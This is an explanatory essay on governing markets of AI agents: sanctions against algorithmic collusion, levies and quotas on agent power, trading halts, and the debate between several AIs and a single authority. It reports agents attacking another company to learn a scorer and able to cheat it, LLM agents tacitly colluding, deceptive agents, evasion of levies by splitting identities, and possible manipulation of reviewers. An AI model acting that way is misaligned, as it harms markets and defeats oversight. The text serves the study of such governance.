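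Under secret rules, honest traders may lose business because of a halt without learning what they did wrong. They would need a way to appeal to someone who knows the rule.

They may also provoke the agents they are supposed to catch. The agents on OpenAI's board did not know how the scorer worked, and they attacked another company largely to find out. Yet if they had known, they could have cheated to get full marks without attacking anyone. OpenAI is now also trying to weaken the motive by training its models to recognise when a task is broken and rewarding them for asking for help or stopping.

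## Sanctions against collusion

Monitoring deters misconduct only if getting caught leads to a penalty. Economists have studied penalties closely for collusion, where they can estimate how much the participants gain and therefore how large the penalty must be. Collusion between AI agents is unusually hard to punish because the agents may never have agreed to anything.

A cartel is a group of companies that agree to keep prices high. In tacit collusion, companies get a similar result without an agreement. Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. Whenever one cuts its price, the other matches it within minutes, so the first wins few customers and both earn less. Eventually both stop cutting prices. Pricing programs can sustain tacit collusion better than people because they can check a rival's price constantly and respond at once.

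### What collusion earns

In a hypothetical market, two sellers of the same product each decide how much to make. The price is 100 minus their total output, and each unit costs 10 to make.

| | Output of each seller | Price | Profit of each seller per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 30 | 40 | 900 |
| Both collude | 22.5 | 55 | 1,012.50 |
| One colludes, the other cheats | 22.5 and 33.75 | 43.75 | 759.38 and 1,139.06 |

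Thirty units each is the competitive outcome because neither seller could earn more by changing only its own output. If both cut output to 22.5, each gains 112.50 a round. Buyers lose 787.50, far more than the sellers' combined gain of 225, because they pay more and some stop buying.

A colluding seller could earn an extra 126.56 by cheating for one round. But if the other seller retaliates by going back to 30 units, the cheater loses 112.50 for each round the retaliation lasts. Two rounds are enough to make cheating unprofitable, so collusion can survive without any agreement.

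A marketplace can make collusion unprofitable with fines if the average fine per round of collusion, counting the rounds it misses, exceeds the 112.50 a seller gains by colluding. The fine has to exceed 450 if the marketplace catches one round in four, and 1,125 if it catches one in ten. The second amount is more than a colluding seller earns in the round.

### Pricing programs that learned to collude

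Much of the concern about algorithmic collusion goes back to *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), which simulated pricing programs that used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. Each program kept a table of the estimated long-run profit from every price it could charge in every situation. It first chose prices at random, updated the table after each round, and gradually settled on the prices that had worked best. The programs could see each other's last price, but they could not communicate and had no instructions to collude.

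Across 1,000 sessions per setting, two competing programs typically ended up with profits 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. High prices alone don't prove collusion, since the programs might have been bad at competing. So Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other then cut its price too, and both gradually returned to the earlier high prices, usually within five to seven rounds. This retaliation made the original cut unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. Programs without memory, which could not retaliate, priced almost competitively.

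Adding competitors reduced collusion without ending it. In one representative setting, profits were 85% of the way to monopoly with two programs, 64% with three and 56% with four.

The main weakness of the experiment is how long the programs took to learn. In a typical setting they needed about 850,000 rounds to stabilize, which would take more than a year and a half at one price change a minute. But prices began to rise much earlier, and a company could train its program in simulation before using it.

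### Petrol stations in Germany

The best field evidence comes from the German fuel market, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) found in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* that profit margins rose after stations adopted such software, but only at stations with local competitors. Two of them, Clark and Ershov (2023), describe the method in an article with the same title.

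Nobody had published a list of the stations that used the software, so the researchers inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how often a station changed its price, how fast it responded to rivals, and how it reacted to oil prices and to the weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four behaviors changed within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, most of them in mid-2017.

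Adopters might have differed from other stations in ways that also affected margins. To allow for this, the researchers used adoption across each station's brand to predict whether the station itself would adopt. On this estimate, the software raised margins by about 15%. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted, and then by almost 40%. (An earlier working paper by Assad and colleagues gave 28%, but for markets with exactly two stations.)

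This pattern suggests collusion because software that only predicted demand better should also have helped stations without competitors. Once every station in a market had adopted the software, stations also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. However, Clark and Ershov know of no direct proof that any station or software company behaved anticompetitively. They also could not tell whether competing stations used the same program. If the stations did, one supplier may have been coordinating its customers, which is a different problem from separate programs learning to collude.

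### Language models need far fewer rounds

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues in which GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 agents ran two firms for 50 rounds. Both firms could make the same two products, but each had lower costs for a different one. The agents could see past prices and outputs and keep notes, but could not talk to each other. In all ten runs that Lin and colleagues reported for this setting, each firm took over the product it made more cheaply. A firm often made about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other.

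Dividing a market like this resembles what cartels do, but it is also partly efficient, since it makes sense for each firm to concentrate on what it makes cheaply. The agents often produced more than a monopolist would have, so buyers were probably better off than under a full monopoly.

Evidence conflicts on whether using different models reduces collusion. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) cites work by Keppo and colleagues in which a larger and more diverse group of language-model agents colluded less. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found that pairs of different models colluded about as much as pairs of copies of the same model. Using copies of one model may make collusion easier, but collusion does not seem to require it.

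### Rules with an "or else"

Computer scientists in the field of normative multi-agent systems have long studied how to make software agents follow rules. A rule in such a system consists of an obligation, a way to detect a breach and a consequence. Without detection and a consequence, it is only a written instruction. For example, one rule from Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues requires each firm to choose its output independently. If a program finds signs of collusion in public market data, the firm gets a warning.

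A system can sometimes prevent a breach instead of punishing it. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) proposes putting a checking program between the agents that run a building and its equipment, so that forbidden commands don't execute. This wouldn't work well against tacit collusion, because making 22.5 units is legal and only the pattern over many rounds is suspicious. By the time anyone sees that pattern, the sellers have already collected part of the gain.

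### Testing written rules against enforced ones

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested how much the consequence matters. They recreated Lin and colleagues' market with two firms and two products, and told every agent to maximise its firm's long-run profit. They used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each playing against a copy of itself and against each of the others. These six pairings played under three regimes, with 90 runs per regime:

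- Ungoverned: the agents had no rules about competition.
- Constitutional: the prompt included a ban on collusion, on restricting output and on leaving products to a competitor. It warned that someone might monitor the agents, but nobody punished breaches.
- Institutional: a separate system monitored the market and punished firms.

The sanctions followed a "governance graph", a public file that lists the states a firm can be in and the permitted moves between them. A firm starts as Active. Continued evidence of collusion can move it to Warning, then Fined, then Suspended. A suspended firm may not produce anything for a fixed period, such as five rounds. Warnings and suspensions expire. A fined firm can return to Active by improving its conduct, in some cases through a short-lived state called Credited.

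One program checks the market data against fixed thresholds. It looks for firms that change output in the same direction at the same time, outputs that stay very similar, high concentration, and specialisation. A second program carries out the moves the graph allows and records each one in a permanent log.

Fines started at 35% of a firm's profit for the round and rose to 75% and then 100%, with a minimum of $200. A firm that improved for two rounds in a row earned a credit, which it could use to lower its fine by one level. Every round, both firms received a notice with their status and advice on how to recover.

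Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares. With shares in percent, the index is 5,000 for two equal sellers and 10,000 for a monopoly. They measured specialisation by how unevenly a firm divided its output between the two products. They compared both measures with the level expected under competition and combined them into a score from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe).

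| | Ungoverned | Constitutional | Institutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| HHI above the competitive level | 49% | 42% | 18% |
| Specialisation above the competitive level (more specialised firm) | 137% | 125% | 27% |

With unit costs of 40 and 50, competition would give an HHI of about 5,400. From that baseline, the averages would correspond to an HHI of roughly 8,000 without rules, 7,600 with written rules and 6,300 with sanctions. The collusion score fell in all six pairings under sanctions, though about a quarter of those runs still showed strong or severe collusion.

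The written ban made little difference on average. Grok-4 Fast's score fell from 3.20 to 2.40 when it played itself, but GPT-5 Mini's rose from 2.93 to 3.60. Each average covers only 15 runs, so some of the variation may be chance. The result is good evidence against relying on a prompt that forbids what the agent's goal rewards, but weaker evidence against written instructions in general. In Paliskara and colleagues' clinic experiment, instructions helped Opus 5 agents a great deal, but those instructions told the agents how to do their job better, and the agents could follow them without giving anything up.

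### What the sanctions changed

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' system issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and took some action in 81 of the 90 runs. In the two-seller example, a 35% fine would be too small if the marketplace caught one breach in four. A colluding seller would pay about 354 when caught, or 89 a round on average, and still come out ahead. A 75% fine would average about 190 a round and make collusion unprofitable. The system therefore depended on frequent detection and on fines that grew.

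The experiment's biggest problem is that it used the same measures to punish firms and to judge the results. The notices even advised firms to diversify, which would lower their collusion score whether or not buyers got a better deal. Total profit fell by 16% compared with the ungoverned market, but fines explain part of that, so it isn't clear how much prices fell.

In the two-seller example, these measures would miss the collusion. The sellers have equal shares whether they compete or collude, so the HHI is 5,000 either way, and with only one product they can't specialise. A check for similar outputs wouldn't help, because honest competitors also produce equal amounts.

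The experiment also can't separate the effect of the fines from that of the advice. The agents under sanctions received specific feedback every round, while those under the written ban got the same general text throughout. A fourth group that received the notices without fines would show how much the fines mattered.

### Human penalties applied to agents

Idowu and colleagues describe how penalties for human cartels could be applied to AI agents. A deposit that an agent forfeits if it colludes is a natural addition, because the agent may disappear before anyone can collect a fine.

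| Sanction | Human example | Version for agents | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | The European Commission fined truck makers €2.93 billion in 2016 | A deduction from the agent's earnings or training score | The agent may not care about the money |
| Lost capabilities | Two Australian executives received five-year bans from managing companies | No access to shared memory, messaging or certain tools | The agent also gets worse at legitimate work |
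| Exclusion | The World Bank barred a contractor for two years | Small trades only, then suspension, then a permanent ban | The agent may return under a new name |
| Forfeited deposit | A landlord keeps a tenant's deposit | The marketplace holds money in advance and keeps it after a breach | Small firms can't afford to tie up much money |

Idowu and colleagues cite simulations by Chica and colleagues in which collusion between Q-learning programs fell almost to zero as the penalty for charging more than the market average increased. But this rule would also penalize an honest seller who charges more for a better product.

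Exclusion can backfire when there are few sellers. If the marketplace suspends one of the two sellers in the example, the other becomes a monopolist. It makes 45 units, charges 55 and earns 2,025. Buyers pay the same price as under collusion, and the remaining colluder earns twice as much. Suspension makes more sense in a market with many sellers, or where a new seller can quickly replace the suspended one.

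A deposit has to cover everything a seller could gain before the marketplace acts. If a case takes ten rounds and the marketplace catches one cartel in four, each seller in the example would need to deposit more than 4,500, or five rounds of honest profit. Established sellers could afford this more easily than newcomers, so large deposits might protect the sellers most able to collude.

### Rewarding the first to report

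Many competition authorities have leniency programs that reduce or waive the fine for the first cartel member to confess. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing the cartel it belonged to.

Leniency can make an otherwise inadequate fine deter collusion, even if the sellers distrust each other only slightly. Suppose the fine in the two-seller example is 400. With a one-in-four chance of getting caught, each seller expects to pay 100, which is less than the 112.50 it gains from colluding. Now suppose that a seller who reports goes free while the other pays the full 400. If each seller thinks there is a 5% chance that the other will report, its expected fine rises to 115, and collusion is no longer profitable.

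It is less obvious what an agent would confess. Idowu and colleagues point out that an agent may have learned to collude without representing collusion internally. A Q-learning program, for example, has only a table of expected profits. A language-model agent might at least keep written plans that its principal could hand over as evidence.

A scheme by Banerjee, which Idowu and colleagues summarise, requires no confession. The marketplace promises to top up the revenue of the first seller that cuts its price if the others retaliate. Retaliation then no longer deters price cuts, so every seller has a reason to cut first. In theory, the promise ends the collusion so quickly that the marketplace never has to pay.

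Another option is to pay separate agents to look for collusion, but the reward would have to be smaller than the penalty for a false report, or sellers' agents might accuse their competitors to collect it. Sellers might also take turns colluding and reporting each other for the reward. Outsiders also need somewhere to send reports. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticised draft European guidelines on serious AI incidents for including no clear route for reports from whistleblowers, users or researchers.

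### Who should pay

A fine affects different kinds of agents differently. A Q-learning program treats it as lower profit and gradually learns to avoid it. A language-model agent reads about the fine in its prompt and may change its behaviour because its instructions tell it to make money. An agent instructed to win market share at any cost could ignore it. Ghoroghi similarly argues that sanctions work only if agents value what the institution can take away.

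The principal should usually pay the penalty for collusion, because it keeps the profit and can change the agent's instructions or replace the agent. If only the agent had to pay, the principal could avoid the penalty by switching to a new agent.

One objection to fining a principal for its agent's collusion is that the principal may not know what the agent has learned. A petrol station owner who bought pricing software probably couldn't tell whether it was colluding. But if ignorance were a complete defence, companies would have a reason not to check. A warning before the first fine, as in the governance graph, gives an innocent owner time to fix the problem.

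The principal also has to pass the penalty on to the agent. If the principal's accounting department pays a fine and the agent never learns of it, the agent will keep doing what led to the fine.

### When the punishment is a mistake

Wrongful fines hurt honest sellers and weaken deterrence. Suppose the marketplace fines colluding sellers in 25% of rounds and honest sellers in 5%. Colluding then adds only 20 percentage points to a seller's risk of being fined, so the fine has to rise from 450 to 562.50 to have the same deterrent effect. Honest sellers then lose about 28 a round on average. If the marketplace fined both groups equally often, even a very large fine would not deter collusion.

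Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' system lets punished firms recover, but it treats them as if they were guilty. A firm recovers by changing its behaviour, which doesn't help if it did nothing wrong. Recovery also requires the HHI to be at or below 6,500, which a firm can't control alone. If its competitor stops making one of the products, the firm's share of that product rises through no fault of its own.

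A fair system would also need an appeal to someone who can cancel the penalty and refund the money. The log would help because it records the evidence behind every fine. Ghoroghi argues that agents should get reasons, an appeal and a remedy even when an automated check blocks them, and treats how to handle the check's mistakes as an open research question. A marketplace could reduce the harm from mistaken fines by holding the money in a separate account until the appeal period ends.

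### From two simulated firms to real markets

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues knew every firm's costs and could calculate how competitors would behave. Operators of real marketplaces rarely have this information, so they can't easily tell collusion from an ordinary shortage or rise in costs. The simulation also had no newcomers, no contracts and no messages between firms, and its models were well behind the best available in late 2026. More capable agents might respond better to sanctions or find ways to collude that the thresholds don't cover.

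Field evidence indicates that pricing programs may collude, but none so far shows that sanctions of this kind would stop them. A marketplace could begin by issuing warnings without fines and checking a sample by hand to learn how often it would have punished honest sellers.

Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities could also test pricing programs before companies use them, much as Calvano and colleagues did when they forced a price cut. A program that retaliated to keep prices high would fail the test. But honest competitors also respond to a price cut by cutting their own prices, so the test would have to run long enough to show whether prices went back up afterwards, and to rule out innocent reasons for the rise.

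Changing what agents can see might reduce the need for punishment. Tacit collusion depends on noticing quickly when a rival cuts its price, so a marketplace could delay price data or publish only averages. This would also make it harder for buyers to compare prices. Germany publishes fuel prices, which helps drivers find cheap petrol but also lets pricing programs track every competitor's prices.

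## Limits on how much power an agent can accumulate

Fines and delayed price data can stop two sellers from colluding, but they don't limit an agent that grows without breaking any rules. In the earlier example, agent A earned 10% a round and agent B earned 5%, and after 50 rounds A held 91% of the total. Preventing this would require a limit on what one agent can hold or use, and someone with the power to impose it. The main proposals therefore start by moving trade between agents into a market with its own rules.

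### A market with a border

Tomašev and colleagues use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another. Its designers have to decide how permeable to make it, that is, how freely money, data and actions can pass between it and the human economy.

A crash in a fully sealed agent market would harm nobody outside it. But no agent in that market could book a real hotel room, and Tomašev and colleagues accept that it "would be useless". In a fully open market, agents would be taking part in the human economy, and Tomašev and colleagues expect something close to this unless someone intervenes.

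Between these extremes, designers can control the flow of money, data and actions separately. Agents could trade in their own currency, with people supervising its exchange into dollars or euros. Limiting each user's deposits to $100 a month would also limit how much of their own money they could lose in a crash. Agents would get data through approved gateways instead of browsing the open web. A person would approve payments, messages and code before they took effect outside the system.

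Each gate makes the market safer but less useful, a conflict that Tomašev and colleagues call the leakage problem. Human approval is probably the most expensive gate. Suppose 10,000 agents each take 20 actions a day that affect the outside world. Spending 30 seconds checking each action would keep more than 200 people busy full time. Even if people checked only the large or irreversible actions, a very capable system might overwhelm or manipulate the reviewers.

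No single company or government can set how permeable the market's border is. If one bank refuses accounts to agents and another welcomes them, money will flow through the second bank. Designers would need many institutions to agree on the border, which may be harder than building the market. Rules may also differ by sector, and riskier sectors might require tests in a sealed market first.

### Six limits inside the market

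Tomašev and colleagues propose several limits for such a market in their two papers. They often don't say who would act, so the third column of the table gives the most likely candidate.

| Limit | What to measure | Who acts | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal starting budgets | Whether each account belongs to a different person | The market's operator | Each person's agent gets the same amount to spend |
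| Charges for costs imposed on others | The burden an action puts on shared resources | The operator, automatically | The agent pays more for a heavier burden |
| Levy on computing power | How much computing power an agent or its owner controls | A regulator | Further growth becomes more expensive |
| Triggered quotas | Share of computing power, number of new agents, sudden jumps in ability | An automated monitor | Quarantine and a cap on resources |
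| Separated sub-markets | Which part of the market a request comes from | A gateway between the parts | The gateway slows, inspects or blocks the request |
| Anti-monopoly measures | The influence, tools and resources of an agent or group | Human investigators | Extra checks, and possibly limits |

The idea of equal starting budgets comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who imagined people with equal purchasing power bidding for resources. Agents would bid for computing power, datasets or priority in a queue. If two agents want the same holiday flat, one can give way in return for payment and spend the money on something its user cares about more. The result passes Dworkin's "envy test" if no user would swap their own purchases and leftover money for someone else's.

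But agents A and B also started with equal budgets. An equal start doesn't keep the shares equal, because a better agent bids more cleverly and gets more out of what it buys. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and they also acknowledge that the auction leaves out people who have no agent. The operator could issue new credits regularly, as long as nobody collected extra credits under false identities.

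Simulated agents have not always used extra money. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, put 100 language-model agents in charge of a simulated town and gave 20 of them, chosen at random, 5,000 Nepalese rupees each. After 311 steps, the agents still held 96.7% of this money. If agents in a real market hoarded money like this, new credits would equalise their balances without benefiting their users much. But the results changed with the underlying model, so other agents might spend more.

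Charging agents for the harm they cause others works like a pollution tax. For example, an agent might fill a shared database with text that is 95% redundant, making searches slower and less accurate for everyone. Tomašev and colleagues propose a high fee for such text and a low fee for new, verifiable information. They concede that duplicates are sometimes useful, so setting the fee would require a good estimate of the data's value.

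They also suggest a tiny tax on each interaction to discourage agents from bargaining by sending huge numbers of offers. At a tenth of a cent per message, an agent that sent 10,000 offers would pay $10, while one that sent 20 would pay 2 cents. These charges discourage waste more than size, because a huge agent that puts little burden on others would pay little.

A tax on computing power targets an agent's size directly. *Distributional AGI Safety* lists taxes on excessive or dangerous accumulation of computing power, but doesn't set a rate or specify who would collect them. One reason to focus on computing power, given in *How to Count AIs* (2026), is that an agent with more of it can run more copies, reason for longer and remember more, while an agent with none stops running. Computing power is also easier to measure than influence, because data centres can meter it.

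In *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, Ruan (2026) proposes a progressive anti-monopoly tax for an agent economy that runs on the NETX crypto token. Ruan has not yet tested the design in a real market, and works for the NetX Foundation, so has an interest in the proposal.

Quotas can stop an agent's growth at once, while a levy only slows it. If an agent that normally creates five subagents an hour suddenly created 500, an automated monitor could quarantine it and cap its computing power until someone found out why. In an emergency, the operator could also disable the tools that agents use to modify themselves.

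Separated sub-markets make it harder for an agent to extend its power from one area to another. An agent that runs code would have to go through a slower, monitored gateway to reach one that provides data, instead of calling it directly. This would also slow down ordinary work. The financial report in the earlier example needed both data and code, so the agents producing it might have to use the gateway several times.

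The anti-monopoly measures are the least developed. Tomašev and colleagues suggest adapting methods for finding powerful people in social networks and adding information about each agent's tools and resources. Inspectors would then look more closely at agents that seek excessive power. It remains unclear what they could do about an agent that gained such power by honest means.

### How large a levy would have to be

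A levy has to cancel A's advantage in growth to keep A from pulling ahead. Both agents start with 50 units. After one round, A has 55 and B has 52.50. Taking 2.50 units from A, about 4.5% of its holdings, makes them equal again. If A grows at rate *a* and B at rate *b*, the levy that keeps their shares constant is 1 − (1 + *b*)/(1 + *a*) of A's holdings, which here is 1 − 1.05/1.10.

A levy of 4.5% takes half of what A earns in each round, and it only preserves the existing shares. If it begins in round 30, when A has 80% of the total, A keeps its 80%. A levy of 10% would shrink A by 1% a round while B grew by 5%, and B would catch up after about 24 rounds.

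The rate would also have to rise as A improves. If A reinvests its money and starts earning 20% a round, a levy of 12.5% is needed to hold the shares constant. At the old rate, A would still grow by almost 15% a round. Giving the revenue to B would allow a lower rate. Before A improves, about 2.3% is enough if both have equal holdings, because each unit taken from A also adds one to B.

Charging every agent a levy at the same rate wouldn't help, since A would pull ahead just as quickly. The levy has to fall more heavily on large agents, which gives them a reason to look small. Suppose it applies only to agents with more than 200 units. In round 30, A has 872 units and would pay about 44 in the next round. If it splits into ten identities with 87 units each, none of them owes anything for the next eight rounds, and each can split again before it reaches the threshold.

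Splitting would also distort the HHI. A market in which one agent has 40% and 60 others have 1% each has an index of 1,660. If the large agent splits into ten equal agents, the index drops to 220, although the same party still controls 40% of the market.

The obvious remedy is to add up everything that belongs to one principal. Tomašev and colleagues want their limits to cover companies that hold many agents, as well as groups of agents acting together. Groups are harder to limit because a regulator would need evidence that agents with unrelated owners were acting together before it could add up their holdings.

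### What trading halts can and can't do

A levy works gradually, but a crash can be over within minutes. To interrupt fast crashes, stock markets use circuit breakers, rules that automatically pause trading after a sharp price movement.

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 shows that a brief pause in trading can help stop a fall in prices. According to the official US investigation, one fund's program was selling about $4.1 billion of stock index futures. It set its rate of selling by the volume of trading, without regard to price. Other programs bought the futures and quickly sold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. The futures exchange in Chicago then automatically paused trading for five seconds. Prices stopped falling soon afterwards and began to recover.

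The US already had rules for halting the entire stock market, but they required a fall of at least 10%, and the market fell by about 9%. The US later lowered the threshold. Trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls by 7%, and again at 13%, and ends for the day at 20%. A separate rule, "limit up-limit down", keeps each stock within a band around its recent average price. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the stock stops for five minutes.

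Such rules may not suit language-model agents. Wang and Saxena (2026) tested three models in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, and all three sold their entire position after reading one fake headline. In simulated markets with 400 agents that behaved this way, the headline caused a crash in every run. Limit up-limit down never paused trading in the 300 runs with the fake headline. All the agents' orders arrived within one decision cycle, which was probably too fast for a rule that waits to see whether a price recovers.

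Agents could also worsen an ordinary crash without any fake news. When Wang and Saxena added 400 agents that sold as prices fell, a crash the size of 2010's deepened from 9.2% to 17.3%.

Two controls prevented both effects. One froze orders without waiting for a language model to respond, and the other enforced hard limits on losses in software outside the model. This is good evidence about where to place such controls, though it comes only from a simulation. None of the 15 academic trading systems that Wang and Saxena reviewed described the first control, and none of the seven with public code enforced the second. Commercial systems may have better controls.

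Tomašev and colleagues would halt agent markets in response to the warning signs their monitor tracks, as well as price movements. A company can also set limits for its own agents. Reid and colleagues suggest caps on how often an agent acts, how much it consumes in total and how often it calls its tools. A company can impose these caps without anyone else's agreement, but they don't restrain other companies' agents.

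A halt across several platforms would be harder to organise, because agents could continue on any marketplace that didn't pause. Reid and colleagues found no convention for stopping agents across platforms, and it is unclear whether an operator that triggered such a halt would have legal protection from customers who lost money.

Halts can also make a panic worse. In January 2016, China introduced rules that paused stock trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The rules closed the market twice in four days, and the regulator suspended them, acknowledging that traders rushing to sell before a halt may have pushed prices towards the thresholds. Agents could react to an approaching threshold even faster. Even a successful halt only delays the problem, because if A held 80% of the market before the pause, it will still hold 80% afterwards.

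### Punishing size or punishing abuse

Under US and EU competition law, a company may become dominant by offering a better product, but it may not exclude competitors unfairly, for instance by selling below cost until they give up. In her lecture slides *Regulation*, Joanna Bryson notes that someone has to be best and that this is no crime, but that a company that is "too big" has special obligations to show that it isn't abusing its position.

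Bryson also traces how the purpose of these rules narrowed. People first worried about companies too powerful for a democracy to govern, but that worry softened into one about economic inefficiency, and then about prices. The older worry fits a dominant agent much better, because such an agent might charge low prices and still resist every attempt to correct it.

Investigating abuse takes a long time. The European Commission opened its case over Google's shopping service in November 2010 and imposed a fine of €2.42 billion in June 2017. It can order a company to stop before an investigation ends, as it did with the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019, but even that took almost four months. By comparison, if each round in the example lasts an hour, A goes from 50% to 80% in 30 hours.

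Besides the speed at which an agent could grow, another reason to limit its size is that a dominant agent may be able to refuse to pay a fine. However, nobody has yet seen an agent take over a market within hours. An agent might double its money that quickly, but attracting customers takes longer and building data centres takes years. Where growth takes months, rules against abuse and the power to issue urgent orders may be enough, without restricting honest agents.

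In faster markets, it seems best to impose a temporary quota on agents that are large or growing rapidly, and to require proof of abuse for lasting penalties. The EU's Digital Markets Act already does something similar by giving large online platforms above certain thresholds extra duties, such as letting users move their data elsewhere, even if nobody has shown abuse.

An agent could also grow honestly until it has 90% of the market. Competition law would mostly allow this, which is reasonable as long as customers can still switch and people can still shut the agent down. If either becomes impossible, waiting for proof of abuse before intervening would be a mistake.

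### Who would lose, and who would leave

A levy that takes half of A's earnings also affects A's customers. If A earns more because it finds machinery faults that B misses, slowing A's growth leaves more faults unnoticed. A quota could be worse, because A might have to turn customers away.

High earnings don't always come from being useful, though. In Project Deal, better agents got higher prices for the same items, so their sellers gained at the buyers' expense. Ruan cites a simulated economy, La Serenissima, in which 31.4% of agents behaved deceptively during crises and gained wealth 234% faster than honest agents. A levy treats such gains the same as those from useful work. A regulator could reduce the harm by exempting computing power that serves customers and charging for what an agent keeps in reserve or uses to create more agents. However, an outsider may struggle to tell these uses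 apart.

Choosing the threshold is also difficult. The American trading halt in force in 2010 required too large a fall in prices, and China's thresholds may have been too low and too close together. Stock exchanges have decades of price data, but nobody has comparable data on how agents accumulate power. A low threshold would burden ordinary successful companies, and a high one might take effect only when the agent could already resist. Measuring growth as well as size would identify A in the first few rounds, when it has little more than half the total, but it would also flag every successful newcomer.

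Agents shouldn't set these thresholds themselves. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a blockchain-based market in which agents decide on budgets and deadlines for their work, while people set the conditions for freezing an agent. This keeps the most important thresholds out of agents' direct control, though an agent might still influence the people who set them.

A may also leave for an unregulated market if it could grow faster there than the 5% a round it manages under the levy. Tomašev and colleagues mention that the law could forbid dealing with unregistered agents. They also suggest safety certificates that let agents charge more, which would give those agents a reason to stay.

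Control over computing power could provide stronger leverage, since A needs it wherever it trades. But A could rent it in a country that doesn't take part. A strict levy that is easy to escape by moving abroad could therefore drive the fastest-growing agents to places where nobody is watching them. It would be wiser to secure the cooperation of the main data centres and payment companies first, and raise the levy later.

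Nobody has tested these limits at full scale. Tomašev and colleagues say many of their measures still need development. Ruan and Zhang designed their experiment for 50 to 1,000 agents, Regmi and colleagues used 100, and the crashes in Wang and Saxena's study involved 400. All of these agents operated in environments the researchers built, so they could not move their business to another country or hire a lawyer.

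As a next step, Tomašev and colleagues recommend small pilots with real consequences, such as agents that manage a university's electricity, a city's delivery vehicles or a farming district's water supply. These could show whether equal budgets lead to fair results and whether halts start in time. They would show much less about the anti-monopoly measures, because a university could switch off an agent that became too powerful.

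## Whether several AIs can keep one another in check

A university can switch off an agent that breaks its limits, but people may one day face agents that they can't restrain by themselves. One proposal is to maintain several powerful AIs that restrain each other. The main alternative is a single AI or authority that nobody can challenge, which would at least end the struggle for dominance. Both proposals concern AIs much more capable than today's, so the support for them is mostly arguments, comparisons with human politics and simple models.

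### The case for several AIs

The Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a chapter of the book *Gaming the Future*, treats civilisation as a kind of superintelligence that combines the knowledge of millions of people and institutions. They mostly cooperate because both sides gain. The chapter proposes extending the rules of this system to AIs instead of building one AI to replace it. An agent that is small compared with all the others combined depends on them for much of what it needs, so it has a reason to defend the rules that let it trade with them.

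The institute takes the US Constitution as its model. The framers wanted above all to prevent tyranny, so they gave each official limited powers and set the institutions against one another, accepting that this would make government slower. A company could copy the idea by having one agent propose a payment, another approve it and a third audit the accounts, with none able to do another's job. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, which summarises the book, adds that extending human checks to AIs would require strong computer security. Without it, the agent that proposes payments could break into the one that approves them.

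In WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, David Brin, a science-fiction writer who trained as a physicist, proposes dividing AI into separate individuals of roughly equal strength and rewarding them for reporting one another's misconduct. Each powerful AI would keep a core record of its identity in one piece of hardware, which customers and rivals could contact to check whom they were dealing with. Weaker AIs would need a stronger one to vouch for them. Others would refuse to do business with any AI that failed the check.

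Brin relies on AIs because he thinks only they will be quick enough to catch other AIs cheating. Brin (2026) still regards this kind of rivalry as the only thing that ever tamed powerful people, though he admitted in the WIRED essay that he didn't know whether it would work on AIs. One of the rewards he suggests, extra processing power for informers, could undermine the plan. If the best informer gets more after every report, it will gradually outgrow the other AIs. Paying the informer's principal instead would reduce this problem.

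Ramez Naam, a technology writer, also draws on history, pointing out that plural societies have done the most for their people's freedom and welfare, and that concentrated power caused some of the greatest catastrophes of the last century. He thinks the fear of a runaway AI comes largely from thought experiments, so anyone who wants a singleton has to prove the case. The contrast between historical evidence and thought experiments is less sharp since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without instructions to do so, although a break-in is far from a takeover.

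One reader replied to Naam that diversity isn't good in itself, and asked him to imagine a wonderful diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The objection is fair, because a well-behaved majority can protect everyone if it can block an attack, as it often can in computer security, but is much less help against a weapon that does irreparable damage on its first use.

### The case for a single authority

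Some dangers persist because nobody can make everyone stop. Suppose ten companies are building stronger and stronger AIs, and all ten companies would be safer if each spent six more months on testing. A company that did this alone would fall behind, so none does. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), Bostrom argued that a singleton could end such races, including arms races and a wasteful rush to colonise space. It could also stop one state or group from using a decisive technology against the rest.

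Bostrom suggests in *The Future of Human Evolution* that competition might also gradually eliminate everything that people value, for instance if agents that spend anything on art or leisure lose out to agents that don't. He argues that if evolution takes this course by default, only a singleton could prevent a disaster in the long run, but he sees no strong reason to believe either way about whether it does.

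Nobody can correct a singleton's mistakes from outside. A badly run country may fall behind its neighbours, lose people to emigration or copy a more successful system, but none of this can happen to a singleton because it has no neighbours. The Foresight Institute also warns of a danger before a singleton exists, because a government that expected a rival to build one would have a reason to attack first, even if its fear was mistaken.

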